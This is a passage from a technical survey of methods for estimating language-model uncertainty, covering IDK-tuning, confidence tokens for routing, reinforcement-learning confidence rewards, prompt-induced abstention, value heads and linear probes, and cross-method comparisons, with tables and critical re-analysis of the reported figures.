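| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model, always answers | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| IDK-tuning | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

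Training did not reduce the model's recall on TriviaQA. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, the trained model answered only about 26% of the questions (calculated as recall divided by precision). Wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%, but right answers also fell, from 35.5% to 20.5%, so F1 ended up lower than the untrained model's.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the losses assigned to wrong answers and checks. With the earlier losses of 100 for a wrong answer and 35 for a check, the average loss per PopQA question is 64.5 for the untrained model, 31.6 for the IDK-tuned model, 33.9 for semantic entropy and 35.1 for the confidence threshold. On TriviaQA the figures are 48.0, 29.6, 32.3 and 31.9, in the same order. Most of the reduction comes from abstaining at all, and the special token lowers the loss by only two to four points more than the other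 two methods.

Semantic entropy also came within 0.3 to 1.7 points of IDK-tuning's F1 on all five sets of factual sentences. It requires no training, but the model must generate several answers to every question, while IDK-tuning only requires training once, in advance. Cohen and colleagues also checked whether the extra text had simply taught the model more facts. They found that it had not, because training on the same text with the ordinary loss left accuracy at 52.2% on TriviaQA and 35.2% on PopQA.

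The training is fragile, and without the cap and the penalty, models learned to put most of their probability on [IDK] everywhere. Even with both, the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters) collapsed toward giving every token the same probability. At its worst, the larger of the two predicted no token correctly. Both models started with a probability for [IDK] so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the resulting updates enormous. A model with 410 million parameters started with a probability below 5 in a billion, which was still large enough to prevent the collapse.

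IDK-tuning also changed the ordinary words Mistral-7B wrote. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of its incorrect outputs and found that 16% were abstentions with words such as "unknown" or "mystery". An overseer who looks only for the [IDK] token would count these abstentions as answers.

### Judging an answer after writing it

In IDK-tuning, the token replaces the answer, so the model must decide whether to abstain before it has written an answer to judge. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* got better overall results with the token at the end of the response than at the beginning or in place of the answer. With the token at the end, its probability stayed near zero until the last stage of the response, so the model had most of its answer available as evidence.

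Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, also put the signal at the end of the answer. Their method, Self-REF, adds a "confident" token and an "unconfident" token to the vocabulary. Before fine-tuning, the model answers every training question. Chuang and colleagues append the "confident" token to each right answer and the "unconfident" token to each wrong one, then fine-tune the model on these labeled answers.

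Every "unconfident" training example contains a wrong answer, which the model could learn to repeat. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude the words of the wrong answers from the training loss, so that the model learns to write "unconfident" after such an answer but not to write the answer itself. In a test on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, routing was more accurate with this exclusion than without it.

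An overseer can read the token in the text, but Chuang and colleagues use the probabilities behind it:

confidence = P("confident") / ( P("confident") + P("unconfident") )

The formula is the same as for P(True), but the two tokens get their meaning from training. It also gives a finely graded score. Models without this training wrote numerical confidences that clustered on a few values, which leaves an overseer few thresholds to choose from.

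The main test was routing. A small model answers every question, and those with the lowest scores go to Llama3-70B, a larger and slower model. Chuang and colleagues measured the share of questions that had to go to the larger model for the system to match the larger model's accuracy. With Llama3-8B as the small model, the shares were:

| Score used for routing | MMLU (general knowledge) | OpenbookQA | GSM8K (mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
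| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-REF tokens | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Answer probability, fine-tuned model | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Answer probability, untrained model | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Written confidence, untrained model | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |

The fairest comparison is with the fine-tuned model's answer probability, because fine-tuning also makes the small model better at the task. Compared with that baseline, the confidence tokens greatly reduced the share of questions routed to the larger model on MMLU and MedQA, but reduced it by only five percentage points on GSM8K. With Mistral-7B as the small model, Self-REF still had to route between 50% and 75% of the questions.

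Chuang and colleagues stress that the best-calibrated score was not always the best for routing. On MMLU, the fine-tuned answer probability had a Brier score of 0.206, against 0.320 for the tokens, yet it needed more than twice as much routing. Routing depends on which answers rank lowest, so a poorly calibrated score can still route well. But the 0.320 seems inconsistent with the tokens' reported ECE of 0.040. The Brier score's reliability term cannot exceed the ECE and its uncertainty term cannot exceed 0.25, so the score should be at most about 0.29. Chuang and colleagues may have computed the Brier score and the ECE on different scales, so the routing shares are better evidence.

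To test rejection, they also removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions, so that any answer would be wrong and a good confidence score would be low. The tokens separated these questions from the intact ones better than all four baselines did, for both small models and on both tests. This is encouraging because the training data contained no questions without a correct option.

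Changing the subject matter hurt performance more. Llama3-8B, trained on OpenbookQA and tested on MMLU, had to route 70% of the questions instead of about 40%. Chuang and colleagues call the degradation slight, which is true for Mistral-7B (75% instead of 70%) but not for Llama3-8B, which could answer only about half as many questions itself.

Newer models still use trained confidence to route questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sends questions from Qwen3-8B to the stronger Qwen3.7-Flash when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. It sets the threshold to limit the risk of keeping a wrong answer from the small model when the stronger model would have answered correctly. Training that lowered the small model's confidence in its wrong answers let it handle more questions within the same limit.

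### A percentage at the end or a marker along the way

Models that reason at length can make mistakes well before they give an answer. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to state its confidence after its answer and another to write `<uncertain>` wherever in its reasoning it was unsure of a fact. They trained both versions with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

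For the stated confidence p, the reward is

right answer: 2p − p²  wrong answer: −p²

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so on average it is highest when p equals η, the answer's true chance of being right. A wrong answer scores at most 0 and a right one at least 0, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. Guo and colleagues use this formula in their proofs and reward comparisons, but their main text describes a simpler reward, p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one. The simpler reward has an expected value of p(2η − 1), so a model would maximize it by stating 100% whenever η is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. The trained model stated seven different values, which fits the Brier reward better.

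The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Much of the improvement came from lower average confidence, which fell from 87% to 40%. But the model also learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct. Its Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.23 it would have scored by stating 35.8% confidence for every answer. Across five question sets, the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

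Calibration varied much more between datasets. The ECE was 0.033 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, but 0.211 on TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the model was right 68% of the time, but its confidence averaged about 48%. An overseer who applied the same confidence threshold to every dataset would reject too many of its trivia answers.

In a separate comparison, Guo and colleagues relabelled the untrained model's stated confidences instead of training the model. A single fitted correction lowered the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, and a correction that varied with features of the response lowered it to 0.166. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.036, so relabelling achieved a little over half of that reduction without changing the model.

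The marker has a different reward:

| Outcome | No marker | Marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Responses with more than two markers receive further penalties. If the chance of a right answer is η, the expected reward is 5η − 2(1 − η) without the marker and 3.5η with it. Using the marker therefore gives the higher expected reward when η is below 4/7, or about 57%. Training fixes this threshold, as it does for an [IDK] in the text and for rewards that let the model abstain instead of answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes one such reward scheme, TruthRL, which has separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors.

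The marker is useful because it shows where in its reasoning the model is uncertain. When asked where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the trained model correctly named Alice Paul, then wrote the marker where it needed her birthplace. An overseer could look up that one fact. But this works only if the model writes out some reasoning. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, the model immediately answered "golf" instead of water polo, with no marker.

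On six sets of factual questions, training raised the share of wrong answers in which the marker appeared from 46% to about 82%. It also raised the share of right answers in which the marker appeared, from 3% to 36%. Guo and colleagues report the rise for wrong answers as 38.0% to 58.7%, but those figures are shares of all answers. After training, the 58.7% that were wrong and marked and the 10.2% that were right and marked add up to the 68.9% of responses containing a marker. Since 71.5% of all answers were wrong, 58.7% of all answers is about 82% of the wrong ones.

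On another evaluation, the reported coverage is 88.2%, or 576 of 653 wrong answers, compared with 15.1% for the untrained model. The 88.2% is for a system that combines the marker with a linear probe on the hidden states around it. The marker only identifies candidate responses, and the probe decides whether to retrieve evidence. The 88.2% also conflicts with other counts in the paper. The evaluation produced 649 marked responses, of which 499 (76.9%) were wrong, so a probe choosing among them cannot have found 576 wrong answers. The marker alone covered about 76% of wrong answers, and 73% and 76% in two further runs.

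Adding a probe on layer 16 improved modestly on the marker alone. Retrieving evidence for every marked response would be warranted 77% of the time. Adding the probe raised this to 83%, but the probe missed 13% of the wrong answers that the marker had caught. An overseer who sees only the text could therefore act on the marker alone without losing much.

Guo and colleagues also report that marker training raised average accuracy on the six sets from 17.7% to 28.5%. However, the checking program looks for answers on a final answer line, and the share of responses with such a line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. Dividing accuracy by this share gives accuracy per completed answer, which was 30.0% before training and 28.5% after. On this measure, the whole average gain comes from finishing the response in the required form. But results varied by set, with accuracy per completed answer rising from 28%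 to 41% on Natural Questions and falling from 35% to 28% on HotpotQA. The questions that the untrained model failed to finish may also have been harder, which would make the comparison somewhat unfair to the trained model.

The final confidence worked better overall than the marker for deciding when to retrieve evidence, and it triggered fewer retrievals, even though it comes only after the answer. The marker can interrupt an error earlier, but it raises many false alarms.

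### When the prompt produces the abstention

All of these methods assume that a model abstains because it is uncertain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested that assumption by changing only the list of permitted answers. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems in which the model judges from some facts whether a conclusion is true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

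When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate of abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. In one response, the model explained that it chose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The position of the option also made little difference, and most abstentions recurred when the researchers repeated the question three times. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

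Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the models the questions they had abstained on. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so if the models knew the answers to a share α of these questions and guessed the rest, α + (1 − α)/2 = 0.66 and α is 0.32. The models therefore knew the answers to about a third of the questions they had abstained on. The other two thirds seem to have been questions on which they would have guessed. The experiment shows that abstention is an informative but imperfect sign of uncertainty.

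Some of these responses may also not have been abstentions. In this type of logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the facts don't settle the question, and the models gave that reason at least 94.6% of the time when asked to explain their choice. A model that fails to find a proof and concludes that none exists has made a mistake about the problem rather than reported doubt about its own answer. This might explain why the effect was so small on multiple-choice questions, where one of the options is always right.

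The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems where it was the correct verdict and on 34.5% of the others. How much an overseer can learn from an "Unknown" therefore depends on the mix of problems. An "Unknown" is correct 71% of the time if half the problems have no definite answer, but only 22% of the time if one in ten has none.

Wording can shift abstention just as strongly on factual questions, where "I don't know" has only one natural meaning. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. A longer prompt asked for a confidence, set out principles of truthfulness, and announced scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under those scores, answering is better than abstaining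 on average only when the chance of being right is above 70%. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the same questions, up from 29%.

Zong and colleagues required a best guess after every abstention to see whether the model would have been right. Under the plain instruction, GPT-5 mini abstained on 88% of the questions it would have got wrong but also on 53% of those it would have got right. Under the longer prompt, these rates were 64% and 19%, respectively. Zong and colleagues also ranked GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept only the most confident, matching the number it had answered under the longer prompt. This cutoff withheld 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones, slightly better than letting the model decide when to abstain. Averaged over the three models, however, the longer prompt targeted errors better than the cutoff did.

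## Experiments with heads and probes that read the model's internal states

An auxiliary head or a probe computes an uncertainty score from the network's internal states, so the score doesn't depend on how the model words its output. But the head or probe needs training on questions with known answers, and a score that works on those questions may fail on others.

### The value head on new tasks

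Kadavath and colleagues attached a "value head" to a model with 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They trained one version only on TriviaQA and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the results below, the model counts as knowing an answer if more than half of its sampled answers are right.

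| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

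After training on trivia alone, the head ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave them badly calibrated probabilities. Mapping its scores to new probabilities could correct much of that miscalibration, but could do little for LAMBADA, where the head gave low scores to almost every passage and ranked them only a little better than chance. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

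Most of the improvement from the wider training is on tasks that the second version was trained on. But the varied training also helped on one unfamiliar task, GSM8K, where AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75. The head was still poorly calibrated, having gone from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or only how hard the question is. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different texts. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's average was 0.41 and B's was 0.48. The scores do reflect something specific to each model, but the difference is small, and most of the score seems to reflect difficulty that the two models share. In a further test, a head built on A but trained on B's record of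 right and wrong answers predicted B's results almost as well as a head built on B (AUROC 0.85 against 0.87).

P(IK) did change with information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% without further training when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. When Kadavath and colleagues added hints to GSM8K problems, hints leading to a wrong answer also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did.

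### A head on a frozen model

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, left the language model frozen and put more of the work into the head. Their uncertainty head scores single claims inside a longer text, such as the number of Grammy Awards in a singer's biography. A higher score means that the claim is more likely to be false. It works as follows:

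1. The language model writes its text, and another model splits the text into short factual claims, each linked to particular tokens.
2. For every token, the program collects the attention weights on the few tokens before it. These weights come from every attention head, the units that compute attention inside each layer. In a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, three previous tokens give 3,072 weights. The program adds the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.
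3. A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector. The program then adds one learned vector to tokens inside the claim and a different one to all other tokens, which marks the claim to be scored.
4. A small transformer processes the marked vectors together, so the result for one token can depend on the rest of the text.
5. The program averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into a number u between 0 and 1.

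Training uses the binary logarithmic loss, which is −log u for a false claim and −log(1 − u) for a true one. GPT-4o provided the labels by judging whether each claim was supported. Labelling one model's answers to 3,300 requests for biographies cost about $100. The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 5% to the running time.

Shelmanov and colleagues trained the head on biographies and tested it on eight subjects. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which measures how well a score picks out the unsupported claims. Random guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, but on PR-AUC it scores the share of claims that are unsupported, so each result needs comparing with that share. For Mistral 7B the results were:

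| Subject | Random guessing | Best logit-based score | Network on hidden states | Uncertainty head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies (training subject) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
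| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head clearly outperformed the logit-based scores on every new subject. A head trained on English biographies for Gemma 2 9B also worked on biographies in Chinese (0.54, against 0.44 for the best score that needed no training) and German (0.44 against 0.31). These changes are fairly mild, since all the subjects are famous things with encyclopedia entries, the model always writes a few paragraphs about them, and GPT-4o always supplies the labels. Adding the other subjects to the training data raised the results by at most 0.02, perhaps because they were so similar to biographies.

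The choice of internal signals mattered more. With the same design, a head using attention weights and token probabilities scored 0.64 on a validation set of biographies, and one using only hidden states scored 0.58. Adding hidden states to attention weights and token probabilities lowered the score to 0.59. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Heads that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while heads that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting.

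Because the language model is frozen, it writes the same text with or without the head. Developers can therefore add, replace or remove the head without retesting the model's answers. The training labels also stay valid, since they describe text that the model still produces.

Joint training gives up both advantages of freezing the model. Kadavath and colleagues sampled and marked the answers before training the whole model along with the head. If that training changes the answers, P(IK), the head's estimate of the probability that the model knows the answer, describes the earlier model. Developers could answer with the original and score with the trained copy, but then they have to run two models. However, joint training can add information about correctness to hidden states that lacked it, as Li and colleagues suggested for ConfTuner. Even with a frozen model, developers need to test the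 head again if they later retrain the model for some other reason.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a much smaller addition. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, it has 4,097 parameters, which a computer can fit in seconds. The result depends mostly on five choices the researcher makes.

A probe's performance depends partly on how the answers are labelled. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared three kinds of labels: those based on word overlap with the reference answer, those from a model that checks factual consistency, and those from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one common word-overlap measure agreed with a human on 55% of answers, while Gemini agreed on 94%. Probes trained on Gemini's labels also had the highest AUROC. The test labels came from Gemini too, which favours those probes somewhat, but the human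 check also supports using Gemini's labels. Gemini was less reliable on longer texts. It marked every claim in a sample about books as true, so Srey and colleagues used GPT-5.4-Mini for that part of the study.

The token position at which the hidden state is read determines what information it can contain. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reads the hidden state at the end of a request for the model's confidence, once before the model answers and once afterward. Probes on the hidden states from after the answer had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) at most layers.

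The prompt also changes what comes before that token. Srey and colleagues asked two models for the answer alone, for one sentence of reasoning and then the answer, or for step-by-step reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, probes generally did worst with the single sentence of reasoning, even though the models' answers were no less accurate. Srey and colleagues recommend asking for the answer alone, but step-by-step reasoning improved both the answers and the probes on a set of mathematics problems.

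How well a probe works also depends on which layer it reads. *Future Confidence Distillation* fitted a probe at every eighth layer and found that calibration error was lowest around layers 16 to 24 and higher near the end of the network. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, also found that the best layers were between halfway and three quarters of the way through the network.

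Finally, the researcher has to choose the layer on one group of held-out questions and measure the result on another. If the same questions are used for both, the result will look too good. With 200 test questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the best of 30 layers can look a few points better than it is. All answers to the same question should also stay in the same group, or the probe can score well by recognising the question.

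### Probing a forecaster

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) probed Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. A typical question is which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model usually receives a few news articles, reasons about them, and writes an answer with a probability.

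Their main probe is more elaborate than σ(w · h + b). At each token, it compresses the hidden state from layer 21 into two lists of 64 numbers and multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It averages each of the 4,096 products over all the tokens, then applies σ to a weighted sum of these averages. This lets the probe use patterns in how parts of the hidden state vary together.

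The probe and the stated probability ranked 3,020 answers to 302 questions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at about 75% came true 44% of the time.

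The ECE gap is weak evidence for the probe, because the probe learned from thousands of forecasts marked right or wrong. As with P(True), relabelling the stated probabilities could close much of the gap. In a separate mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues relabelled the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration. The relabelled confidence had a slightly better ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), but the probe ranked the answers better than any other score did.

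The result may also look better than it should because of how the probe was chosen. Sarfati and colleagues tried 756 combinations of 36 layers, three kinds of probe and seven positions, and they appear to have picked this one from its results on the test questions. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140, still below the stated probability's 0.178.

They made this choice more carefully for two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, using separate validation questions. The probes' ECEs were 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for the stated probabilities. The probes also ranked answers better, by about 0.1 in AUROC. However, GLM-4.7-Flash's reasoning often contained a draft of the answer. Without those cases, the probe's AUROC lead shrank to 0.055, and zero was within the margin of error.

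Probes on the forecaster's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. An overseer could therefore rank questions by difficulty before the model reasons about them.

### Moving a probe to other questions

Srey and colleagues tested transfer more severely than the experiments with biographies did. They used seven datasets of three kinds: short factual questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They trained linear probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using 19 different summaries of the model's internal states and output probabilities. For Qwen-3-8B, some of the average AUROCs were:

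| What the probe uses | New dataset, same kind of question | New dataset, different kind of question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of attention on the prompt, for each attention head | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Last hidden state of the answer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third is the entropy of the token probabilities. A probe with three weights can fit few of the peculiarities of one dataset, whereas a probe with thousands of weights can learn, for example, what a wrong multiple-choice answer looks like. More complex probes, with a hidden layer, also generally transferred worse.

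A small probe can still fail. A probe using only entropy had an AUROC of 0.42 on different kinds of questions, which is worse than guessing. A probe with only one input number mainly learns whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, and Srey and colleagues found that this relationship could reverse between datasets.

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo suggest that probes transfer poorly because a model has several separate representations of uncertainty. They fitted a linear probe for each of 16 datasets and compared the probes' weight vectors. Most pairs of vectors were nearly at right angles, and most probes did little better than chance on other datasets. Probes did transfer well between some similar datasets, namely three sets of mathematics problems and some sets of factual questions.

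The right angles are weaker evidence than the failed transfer. Suppose two probes estimate the same direction, but each vector also contains random error three times as long as the true part. The expected cosine between them is then about 1/(1 + 3²), or 0.1, which would make the directions look unrelated. Random error is a less likely explanation for the failed transfer, because each probe worked on new questions from its own dataset. But a probe can also fail on other datasets because it learned a shortcut found only in its own, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model represents several kinds of uncertainty separately.

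In either case, an overseer should choose training questions that resemble the ones the system will face. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit within a dataset, so labelling a small sample from the intended use is often feasible.

They also tested probes on claims in long texts. A probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from that set, but averaged 0.62 on eight other sets. It reached only 0.65 on the one that also consisted of biographies, with a slightly different prompt. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because GPT-5.4-Mini checked the first set against reference texts but judged the others without them. Probes trained on the seven question datasets did no better with the last hidden state (0.58). With internal variance they reached 0.68, about the same as plain entropy, which needs no training.

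### When the internal states are closed

Heads and probes need access to the model's internal states, and companies that sell a model as an online service usually don't provide it. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) instead trained a second, much smaller language model to predict confidence from the text of the question and answer. That text can include the first model's reasoning and stated confidence, and training determines how much weight these receive.

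For the training target, Ulmer and colleagues group questions with similar meanings and calculate how often the first model answers each group correctly. The loss is

loss = (predicted confidence − share of right answers in the question's group)²

If the first model gets seven out of ten questions about capital cities right, the target is 0.7 for all ten, including the three wrong answers. A second model that learned these targets perfectly would behave like the forecaster Xia and colleagues simulated, which was well calibrated but whose scores didn't depend on the answer. Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version to predict whether each answer was right. They found better calibration with the group targets, but calibration doesn't measure whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones within a group.

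Another option is to run the closed model's text through an open model and probe that model. Srey and colleagues tried this with claims written by Qwen3-8B. A probe using internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.68 on Qwen3-8B's own internal states, 0.69 on those of the smaller Qwen3-4B, and 0.64 on those of Gemma 3 12B. The method works about as well with a suitable substitute, though the choice of substitute matters. The results also suggest that much of what such a probe detects is how plausible the text is to a language model, and that little of it is specific to the model that wrote the text.

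## Comparisons of the methods on the same questions

Most of the experiments so far tested one method on its developers' own models and questions, against baselines they chose, so their figures can't be compared directly. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, an audit from October 2026, measured three signals on the same questions. The researchers pre-registered it, writing down their hypotheses and tests before seeing the results.

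One study compared three signals of a model's uncertainty: its stated confidence, a linear probe, and the agreement between several sampled answers to the same question. The study used five versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and six sets of questions, some on factual recall and others on mathematical reasoning.

Before comparing the methods, the researchers asked for stated confidence in three slightly different ways. The three formats should have ranked the questions almost identically, with pairwise correlations close to 1, but the correlations were 0.126, −0.069 and 0.247. An overseer who rewords the request may therefore get a nearly unrelated set of scores.

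The expected calibration errors (ECEs) told the researchers little. Pooled over the questions, they were nearly equal, and agreement between samples came out somewhat worse than stated confidence. But stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy whatever the question, much like the forecaster who always says 70%. The signals differed more in resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones. On the 842 questions where all three signals were available, the results were:

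| Signal | Resolution | Square root of resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 18 percentage points |
| Probe | 0.052 | 23 percentage points |
| Agreement between samples | 0.064 | 25 percentage points |

The square root measures how far the accuracy at a given confidence level typically is from the overall accuracy. On this measure, agreement between samples is better than stated confidence, but less than twice as good, and it takes about ten times as much computation.

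Some of this resolution probably comes from differences between the question sets. The researchers calibrated each signal separately for every combination of model and question set, which by itself gives lower scores to the harder sets. Calibration raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the combinations. The matched questions also cover only about a third of the 30 combinations.

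The probe was trained to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, not whether they were right. When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers don't disagree, so the probe learns to predict low uncertainty where an overseer most needs a warning. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on entropy-based labels of this sort failed to separate right from wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A probe trained on correctness might have done better in the audit.

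Only one of the five hypotheses received any support. It predicted that probes would become informative at an earlier layer for factual questions than for reasoning questions. On average, they did so about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for reasoning. The planned test on five layers gave only marginal support (p = 0.052). A follow-up on 21 layers gave clearer support, but the researchers designed it after seeing the first result.

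They had also predicted that disagreements between stated confidence and the other signals would fall into distinct types. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model seemed too hesitant on 86 questions and too confident on 9, but calibrated stated confidence almost never rose above 0.5, so the cutoff produced most of the imbalance. They could not compare the base and fine-tuned 7B models as planned because the base model wrote essentially two confidence values. The data falsified the other two hypotheses.

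### Adding token probabilities

The audit left out the cheapest separate readout, the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, included it in a comparison on Llama 3.2 3B. They also tested CoCoA, a hybrid that calculates

uncertainty = −log P(answer) × average dissimilarity between the answer and other samples

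The product is large only if the model gave the answer a low probability and also produced different answers when asked again. The AUROCs were:

| Question set | Stated confidence | Sequence probability | Agreement between samples | CoCoA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.65 | 0.67 | not given | 0.69 |
| SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
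| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.84 | not given | 0.79 |

Sequence probability ranked the answers at least as well as agreement between samples did, and it needs only one answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues recommend CoCoA as the most reliable method overall, but it needs ten extra samples. CoCoA improved the ranking by at most 0.014 and made it worse on mathematics.

CoCoA's advantage is mainly in calibration. Its ECE on SQuAD was 0.062, compared with 0.122 for sequence probability. These figures are less informative than they look because Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled both scores to a 0–1 range within each test set. An answer's confidence therefore depends on the other questions in the set, and an overseer with a single new question would need a reference set to compute it.

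Stated confidence did badly on mathematics because it hardly varied, averaging 98.8% while the model was right 65% of the time. Asking each question five times and weighting the stated confidences by how often the answers agreed raised the AUROC from 0.55 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Most of that gain presumably comes from measuring agreement.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the confidence scores apply to different answers to the same questions. On TriviaQA, the model was right 50% of the time when it also had to state its confidence, and 61% of the time in the runs that supplied the sequence probabilities.

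### Holding the answer fixed

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* removes this difference. For five models and four question sets, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and changed only the context in which they read the probability of the answer's tokens.

The model had written its answer after the word "Guess:", in reply to a prompt that also asked for a confidence. In that context the token score averaged 0.732. When Kim and Kang placed the same answer after a bare prompt that asked only for the answer, the average fell to 0.149. The difference between token probability and stated confidence changed as a result:

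| Measure | Average size of the difference in the bare context | Average change between contexts | Settings in which the better method changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.304 | 0.287 | 8 of 20 |
| AUROC | 0.145 | 0.189 | 8 of 20 |

Two research groups could use the same model, questions and answers and still disagree about which method is better. The change in AUROC is more serious because relabelling the scores can't correct it. The effect also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters.

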